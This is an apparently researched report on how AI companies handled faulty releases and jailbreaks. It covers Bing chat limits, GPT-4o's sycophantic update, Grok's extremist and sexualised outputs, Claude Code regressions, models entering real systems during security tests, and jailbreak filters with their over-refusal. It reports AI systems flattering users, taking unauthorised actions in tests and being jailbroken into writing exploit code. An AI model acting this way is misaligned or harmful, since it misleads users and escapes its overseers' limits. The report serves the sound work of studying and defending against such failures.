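In these verdicts, a case counts as a failed emergency fix only if the correction itself did harm. If a company releases a rude chatbot on Monday and restores the old version on Tuesday, the case doesn't count, because the harm came from the release and the fix worked. An incomplete fix adds no new harm, so it gets a separate verdict.

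In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. This overcorrection was not an emergency fix, because Google made it before launch, when there was no emergency. The emergency fix was the pause, which blocked good pictures of people along with the bad ones.

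### Microsoft limits Bing chats, February 2023

The new chatbot that Microsoft gave early users in its Bing search engine sometimes went off topic or wrote rude replies in long conversations. Microsoft's post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, says that a few people had chatted for two hours, and that the model could pick up the tone of a user's messages in ways the company had not intended. Microsoft's testers had not run into the problem because their chats were usually short, according to gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning*.

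Microsoft responded by limiting each user to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation, so that earlier messages could not confuse the model. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

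Those figures leave out people between the vast majority and the 1 per cent, such as somebody who usually needed 12 turns to plan a holiday and could no longer finish. Ordinary searches also counted towards the daily total at first. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. It also quotes the Bing team's announcement, days after the first limits, that it was raising them to 6 turns a conversation and 60 a day and would stop counting searches.

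Microsoft kept loosening the limits. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports limits of 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March, rising to 20 and 200 by 27 March. Microsoft also added a counter that showed users how many turns they had left, and let them choose between more precise and more creative answers.

Microsoft's five-answer limit on chats did some harm, but the company knew it was taking long chats away from people and said so. Unlike a new system prompt, the limit left the first five answers unchanged, so Microsoft could raise it gradually and watch for the old problem to return.

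### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then fixed it successfully. The company has reported no new faults from either the Sunday-night prompt edit or the return to the previous model.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

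The company had several chances to notice before the release:

- **Automated tests:** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers:** Some said the model felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users:** They seemed to like the new version.

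OpenAI released the update mainly because users had reacted well to it, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was badly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would score well.

Afterwards OpenAI changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These rules would make a bad release less likely, but they don't cover how to check a prompt change that the company wants to make the same night.

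OpenAI was under less pressure when its models developed a milder fault, a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. It did not find this especially alarming, and found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, when the habit became much stronger. One optional personality, called Nerdy, produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training that personality, and the habit had spread to answers given without it.

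OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which turned out to have the same habit, so it added an instruction against the habit in Codex, its programming assistant. Like the Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt, the instruction mitigated a fault in the model's weights. GPT-4o had an earlier version without the fault, which OpenAI could restore within a day, but the company had to keep the GPT-5.5 instruction in place until it had trained a better model.

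### xAI changes Grok's instructions, 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X, so its mistakes are easy to see. In 2025 xAI had to withdraw changes to Grok's instructions three times.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had made the change "because they thought it would help" and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The employee may have been trying to correct answers they considered wrong, in which case the correction did harm, but Babuschkin gave no sign that anyone had thought the change urgent.

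On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person got round xAI's existing review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

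The third failure began less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code behind Grok's answers on X, which restored a set of old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When people wrote extremist posts, Grok joined in, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the second instruction made Grok follow earlier posts in a conversation instead of responding responsibly.

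xAI found the lines responsible through *ablations*, which means removing parts of the instructions one at a time and seeing how the answers change. It then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI's May reforms dealt mainly with edits to the prompt, but the July change entered through other code, so a reviewer who checked every prompt edit could still have missed it. The round-the-clock team, if it existed by then, did not prevent a long delay. xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July but did not pause Grok's replies until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, after the update had been live for 16 hours. The company could have paused them that morning without knowing which line was to blame.

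xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. In June, after a user complained that Grok was too progressive, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, as The Decoder reports. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a public instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This line is similar to one of the three that xAI blamed, but it is not among them. If it contributed to the failure, the trouble began with a deliberate correction to Grok's politics. Even then, it was not an emergency fix, because Musk had promised it weeks earlier and no fault was harming users.

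The repair did not completely remove the problem. On 9 July, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, which had no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found jokes about MechaHitler. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI announced on 15 July that it had changed the prompt to address both faults (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, while Grok 4's contained it. Linux developers made a similar mistake when they corrected several filesystems but missed tmpfs.

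The search results are harder to deal with because restoring an earlier prompt does not delete what people have written about the failure, and a chatbot that searches the web can still find it.

### xAI restricts Grok's images, January 2026

In early January 2026, people were using Grok on a large scale to undress women and children in photographs. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account saying that "lapses in safeguards" had been identified and urgent fixes were under way.

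xAI made its first reported restriction on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made images for anyone who did not pay, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The measure might have discouraged anonymous users, because a payment can identify someone. But it changed who could make the images on X, not what Grok was willing to make.

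Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed the day after. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop users generating such images on its platform in places where they are illegal (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The second restriction was incomplete by design because it applied only in some countries.

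Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with a series of prompts, in some cases warning that the people in the pictures had not consented. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualized images. Its public account was no longer posting as many of them, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, so xAI had reduced the public harm. But the chatbot would still make them a month after the promise of urgent fixes.

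Desmarais (2026) reports an earlier check, in which a think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That majority may include images that the new rules allowed, because xAI had deliberately given the image generator a mode for adult content. The Reuters test is better evidence because the reporters chose requests that Grok should have refused. With only nine reporters, the test can show that the fix was incomplete but can't measure how often it failed.

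### Anthropic makes Claude Code worse, March and April 2026

The clearest examples of corrections that did harm are three changes Anthropic made to its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes each in detail.

The first change addressed a real complaint about long waits. A model usually gives better answers if it reasons for longer, and Claude Code has a setting for how much effort the model uses. Anthropic had set the default to high for Claude Opus 4.6, and some users waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. In its tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent at this setting and much faster for most tasks.

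Lowering Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium ended long waits for some people, but it gave everyone who kept the default a weaker assistant. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. After 34 days the company changed the default back to high, because users said they would rather start with better answers and choose less effort for simple jobs.

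Anthropic made the second change on 26 March to try to save time and money. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps recently used conversations in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request faster and cheaper, but a conversation drops out of the cache if the user is away for long. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to shorten the conversation by removing old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it removed old reasoning again at every later turn.

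Suppose the shop's engineer asks Claude Code to repair the telephone check. Claude works out that the gift-card page uses the same code and must not require a phone number. When the engineer returns from a lunch of more than an hour, the program discards that reasoning, as intended. Claude looks at the code again and reaches the same conclusion, but the program discards that too at her next message. Claude may then repeat its work or make the edit it had decided to avoid. Altering the conversation each time also kept the cache from helping, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

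The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in old sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

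The third change was meant to make the new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. The older model, Opus 4.6, received the same instruction, although it had not needed the correction. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks without finding a problem. When it later removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, scores on one test fell 3 per cent for both models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

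The timing made the problems harder to diagnose. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had dealt with the first two problems and two days before it introduced the third. Each change also affected a different group of users, so the complaints looked like a general decline with no single cause.

None of the three changes was an emergency fix. The first responded to complaints, the second was meant to improve efficiency, and the third had weeks of testing, though Anthropic's first set of tests did not reveal the fault. More time therefore might not have made the other companies' corrections safe.

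The company promised several reforms on 23 April:

- More employees will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests for each model, including tests of individual lines.
- An instruction meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will have a waiting period and a gradual release.

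Anthropic also improved its code-review tool and reset all subscribers' usage limits. Even if it had released the word limits gradually, users' complaints might not have revealed a 3 per cent drop, so broader tests are a better remedy for that fault. A gradual release would be more useful for the second fault, because users who returned to an old session would have encountered it repeatedly.

### Models enter real systems during security tests, summer 2026

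In these cases, the companies had to correct how they tested their models. To measure how well a model can break into computers, AI companies give it practice targets, usually with its cyber safeguards turned off. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, but it was misconfigured.

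Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access for a test and took actions that nobody had authorised. Disconnecting the test environment from the internet would prevent the first type of incident, but tests that need internet access require other controls.

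To find out how far the problem went, Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but they missed a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Their agreement, initially for eight weeks, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. These steps are investigations rather than quick changes to a model in use, so the test for a failed emergency fix does not apply.

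### Which corrections did harm?

The table applies the test to each case in which a company changed a product.

| Case | Trigger | Change | Time taken | What broke | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | Rude or confused replies in long chats | Limits of 5 turns a chat and 50 a day | First loosened within days | Legitimate long chats | Minor harm that Microsoft accepted |
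| Google, February 2024 | Wish to show a range of people | Tuning before release | Not an urgent change | Pictures of historical people | Not an emergency fix |
| xAI, February 2025 | Unclear | Prompt told Grok to ignore certain sources | Reversed when users noticed | Answers about Musk and Trump | Harmful change, but no sign of urgency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sycophantic update | Prompt edit, then rollback | Prompt edited two days after full release; rollback took about 24 hours | Nothing reported | Fix worked |
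| xAI, May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt change | Stricter reviews and public prompts | Announced within about two days | Nothing reported | No harm from the correction; reforms too narrow |
| xAI, July 2025 | Old instructions returned | Pause, then removal of the old code | 16 hours until the pause | Nothing new, but related faults in Grok 4 | Incomplete fix |
| xAI, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Limits on payment, clothing and location | 6 and 11 days after the promise of urgent fixes | Nothing new, but the chatbot still made such images | Incomplete fix |
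| Anthropic, 4 March 2026 | Claude Code seemed to freeze | Lower default effort | Reversed after 34 days | Quality of answers | Harmful correction, but not an emergency |
| Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Slow, costly return to old sessions | Removal of old reasoning | Fixed after 15 days | Claude's record of its own reasoning | Harmful change, but not an emergency |
| Anthropic, 16 April 2026 | Wordy new model | Word limits in the prompt | Reversed after 4 days | Coding quality | Harmful correction, but tested for weeks |

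Microsoft's chat limits are the only emergency fix in the table that clearly did harm, and the harm was small. The fastest responses were also the simplest. Microsoft limited chat length, OpenAI restored an earlier model, and xAI paused Grok's replies. None required understanding the fault first, and all were easy to undo. This fits the earlier evidence that emergency fixes can be safer than ordinary ones when they involve little new work.

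The prompt edits had mixed results. OpenAI's edit seems to have helped for the day or so before the company restored the old model. xAI's prompts needed further correction, and Anthropic's word limits made Claude Code worse despite weeks of testing. A prompt edit is as quick as a rollback, but it creates a combination of model and instructions that nobody has used before, whereas a rollback usually returns to one that millions of people have tried.

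Companies also tended to protect the route that had just failed. xAI tightened its control of prompt edits in May, but other code caused the trouble in July. It restricted Grok's public account in January, but the chatbot still made the images. Similarly, after Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, a different kind of unstaged change caused the next outage before the company had finished its reforms.

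Ordinary users were important in finding almost all of these faults. The companies' tests either left out the behaviour that went wrong, as with GPT-4o, or did not resemble real use, as with Microsoft's short chats. But users' reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback. A company that waits until it is certain may leave a fault in place for weeks, but reacting to every complaint will lead to many unnecessary changes, each with its own risk.

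### How selective are the public accounts?

These cases cannot show how often rushed fixes fail, because companies choose what to publish and mostly explain failures that the public has already seen. A company that broke something minor with a hurried prompt edit and corrected it within an hour would have little reason to report it. Successful emergency fixes are probably missing too. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little detail. Users noticed the flattery anyway, but they might have missed a milder fault.

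The first explanation is often incomplete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* promised better training and more safeguards but said little about how the update had passed its checks. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account that followed within days. That account still does not give the wording of the Sunday-night prompt change. Outsiders had to rely on Pliny the Liberator, a hacker who claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the change, according to Fortune (2025).

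In September 2025, Anthropic had an open incident about degraded answers from some Claude models. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, and it closed the incident on 17 September. The closure suggests that the repairs worked, but the log doesn't show what they changed, because Anthropic left the technical explanation to a separate postmortem.

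Companies also decide how to describe their mistakes. xAI said an employee had acted alone in February and that somebody had broken the rules in May, but it did not explain why one person could change the prompt of a public chatbot. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with its account, because the model's weights stayed the same in March, but the company knowingly chose a setting that had been slightly less intelligent in its own tests. Most of its customers would have noticed only that the answers were worse.

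The detailed accounts are still useful, particularly where they include embarrassing facts, which a company has little to gain from inventing. OpenAI disclosed that its testers had raised doubts, and Anthropic disclosed that its reviews had missed a bug for two weeks. But companies that publish detailed accounts also look more accident-prone than competitors that stay silent, so the number of incidents each has published is a poor guide to which one handles emergencies best.

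## Can a lab block a spreading jailbreak without blocking legitimate users?

A lab can usually block a known jailbreak within days or weeks, but a filter made that quickly tends to block legitimate requests too. Anthropic had to make such a filter in June 2026, and it interfered with routine programming.

A filter suits an emergency because it doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the over-refusal that retraining can cause. But it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and people who write jailbreaks try to make that difficult.

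### Why isn't it enough to block the published wording?

Blocking only the posted text is an incomplete fix because users can reword it. The company needs to block the general strategy behind it.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a filter could learn a strategy from a single example. They used six known strategies and three language models, including GPT-4o, and their best method had these steps:

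1. Collect one successful jailbreak for each strategy.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at many different harmful requests.
3. Train a filter on the imitations, along with ordinary requests that it should let through.
4. Test the filter on new attacks of the same kind, on altered versions it has never seen, and on harmless requests.

The trained filter cut the success rate of the same kind of attack by 99.6 per cent and of altered versions by 93.6 per cent. Another method had a language model write text patterns for the filter to match. It cut the success rate of the same kind of attack by more than 93 per cent, but lost much more of its effect against altered versions than the trained filter did.

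All the methods made the system refuse harmless requests more often, though the trained filter did so only slightly. Peng and colleagues had adjusted it to keep the refusal rate roughly unchanged. They also suspect that the filter improved partly because it was being trained on this type of everyday request for the first time. A company whose filter had already been trained on its users' requests would not get that benefit.

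Writing more imitations helped greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. This is useful in an emergency because a company can generate thousands of examples quickly. However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a jailbreak until one version gets past the new filter. The method also depends on the company noticing the first successful attack.

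### How a small error rate blocks thousands of requests

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones. It stops 95 harmful requests, but it also blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones, because legitimate requests are far more common.

Filters of this kind give each request a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold is the fastest way to make the filter stricter, since it requires no training. Suppose the company does this on the night a jailbreak begins to spread, and the filter now blocks 98 per cent of harmful requests but also 2 per cent of harmless ones.

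| | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | About 5,000 | 53 |
| Stricter threshold | 98 | About 20,000 | 204 |

The change blocks three more harmful requests and 15,000 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern a biological weapon, but not if they concern something anyone can find with a search engine.

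A stricter threshold may not stop the new jailbreak. Suppose the filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.8 or more. A jailbreak that scores 0.3 gets through. To stop it, the company would have to block everything that scores 0.3 or more, including many ordinary questions about medicine or programming. Training the filter on examples of the jailbreak can raise the jailbreak's score while leaving most other scores roughly unchanged. This takes longer than changing the threshold but blocks fewer legitimate requests.

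A catch rate of 95 per cent also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 64 per cent. But making a weapon requires many correct answers, so a single success is less useful than a method that works repeatedly. Researchers therefore worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most of the questions in a dangerous field.

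### Filters trained from written rules

A company can also prepare for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this, starting with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. In chemistry, for example, it allows explanations of school lessons but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each rule, in varied styles and languages. The researchers used these examples to train two filters, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

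Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One attack seemed to succeed because a programming error let users receive a little more text after the filter had flagged it.

The early version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built another, focused on chemical weapons. The new version refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts that it had not been trained on, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real users' requests and added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model. These figures are good, but they come from automated tests, and the people who spent 3,000 hours attacking the system had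 faced the earlier, stricter version.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later found a weakness in the two separate filters. An attacker could make the request and the answer each look harmless, so that the harm was clear only when both were read together. The researchers therefore built a filter that reads both, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. In their final system, a *probe* first checks numbers that the model already calculates as it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. Of a million requests, the probe sends about 55,000 to a larger filter, and the system refuses 500.

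The researchers had people attack each system. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
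| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly much cheaper to run than the first, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it were no better than the first, we would expect about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one or none. The researchers do not report what share of attacks the whole final system catches. On a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their best probe alone let about 1.4 per cent succeed, but stored attacks can't adapt to a new filter.

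A filter with a low average refusal rate can also refuse some users often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did. If all 500 refusals in a million requests were mistakes and fell among 5,000 questions from chemists, the average rate would still be 0.05 per cent, but the chemists would have one in ten questions refused.

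### How well have these defences held up?

Determined experts can still get past the filters. Some outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They also describe research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Filter quality evidently varies a great deal between models.

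Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It had two outside organisations test the model's cybersecurity filters and a third, Gray Swan, run automated attacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic decides what counts as critical.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026

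The best-documented attempt to block a jailbreak in a hurry began three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of this and placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone.

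Over the next two weeks or so, Anthropic trained a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If the filter blocks a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By the previous chapter's test, this emergency fix did harm, although the company knew about the harm and accepted it. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the filter blocks, or how well it works on variants of the technique. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that they were extremely strong.

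Security may have improved little despite the harm. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a *safety margin*. Amazon's technique got past the filters but, in Anthropic's view, reached only the low-risk requests inside the margin. A wide margin can make a small jailbreak less urgent, but it also blocks legitimate users' requests even when there is no emergency.

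### Which legitimate requests did the filters block?

Security specialists complained about Fable 5 even before the new filter. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that it rejected anything loosely connected with cybersecurity, even requests to read a blog post, and another specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, according to SC Media. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, but that their own team saw significantly more false blocks on security work, often triggered by terms as ordinary as "CVE".

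Both figures could be right, because a security team asks far more questions of this type than the average user. The 5 per cent is also about a hundred times the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues measured. However, the two rates may not count the same thing, and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects.

Users can report a false block only if they notice it. Anthropic at first hid a separate set of Fable 5 safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced AI models. It later apologised, made the safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters (statement quoted in Fortune, 2026).

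Biology was the most restricted subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic narrowed the filter by 7 August. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to detail which harmless uses to allow, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. People can now ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to the weaker model.

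A filter made overnight is likely to be too broad, because a rule like "block biology" is quick to write, and listing the thousands of harmless things people ask about biology takes weeks. Anthropic says it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months without the broad filter.

In September, Claude Code users could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters with Fable 5.1. This was partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software flaws, the activity described in Amazon's report. The filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, according to the model's system card, a safety report published by Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests,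 and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

Percentages like these are hard to judge without the starting number. A 60 per cent cut leaves 2 interruptions if there were 5, and 20 if there were 50. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of false blocks.

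### Letting vetted users through

Some requests are impossible to judge from their wording. A criminal and a hired tester may both ask for code that exploits a flaw, but only the tester has the owner's permission. A company that knows who is asking can relax the filter for people who are very unlikely to misuse the answer.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, as of October 2026:

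| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

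Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. Organisations must also meet security requirements, since a stolen account would give a criminal the same access. Some activities, such as the mass destruction of data, stay forbidden at every level. A similar programme gives life scientists access to Mythos models.

These programmes reduce false blocks, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still find allowed work blocked. In an emergency, the programmes help only people who have already joined. A tester who first encounters a stricter filter on the night of its release may wait more than two weeks for approval, perhaps longer than the emergency lasts.

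### How do labs receive reports of jailbreaks?

A lab that hears about a jailbreak before it spreads has more time to make a precise filter. Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, according to its 2025 safeguards report.

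Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these arrangements leave large gaps. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both required researchers to be admitted to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which may stop them from warning other companies with the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is open to anyone and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

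Labs also need to decide which reports are emergencies. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other factors.

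Under this rule, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4j flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would probably have rated low too, if weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have prevented a rushed filter, but only if the government had accepted the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that labs have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. They want an independent body to grade reports, alert every affected company and publish how long fixes take.

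Outsiders know little about how quickly labs respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It gives no deadline for finishing a fix and no target for less severe cases.

### Is this an endless chase?

Critics can reasonably object that quick filter updates never stop jailbreaks for good, because attackers adapt and the company has to update the filter again. Each update may also block more legitimate users. Peng and colleagues themselves note that people have publicly broken leading defences within hours of release, and Anthropic accepts that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

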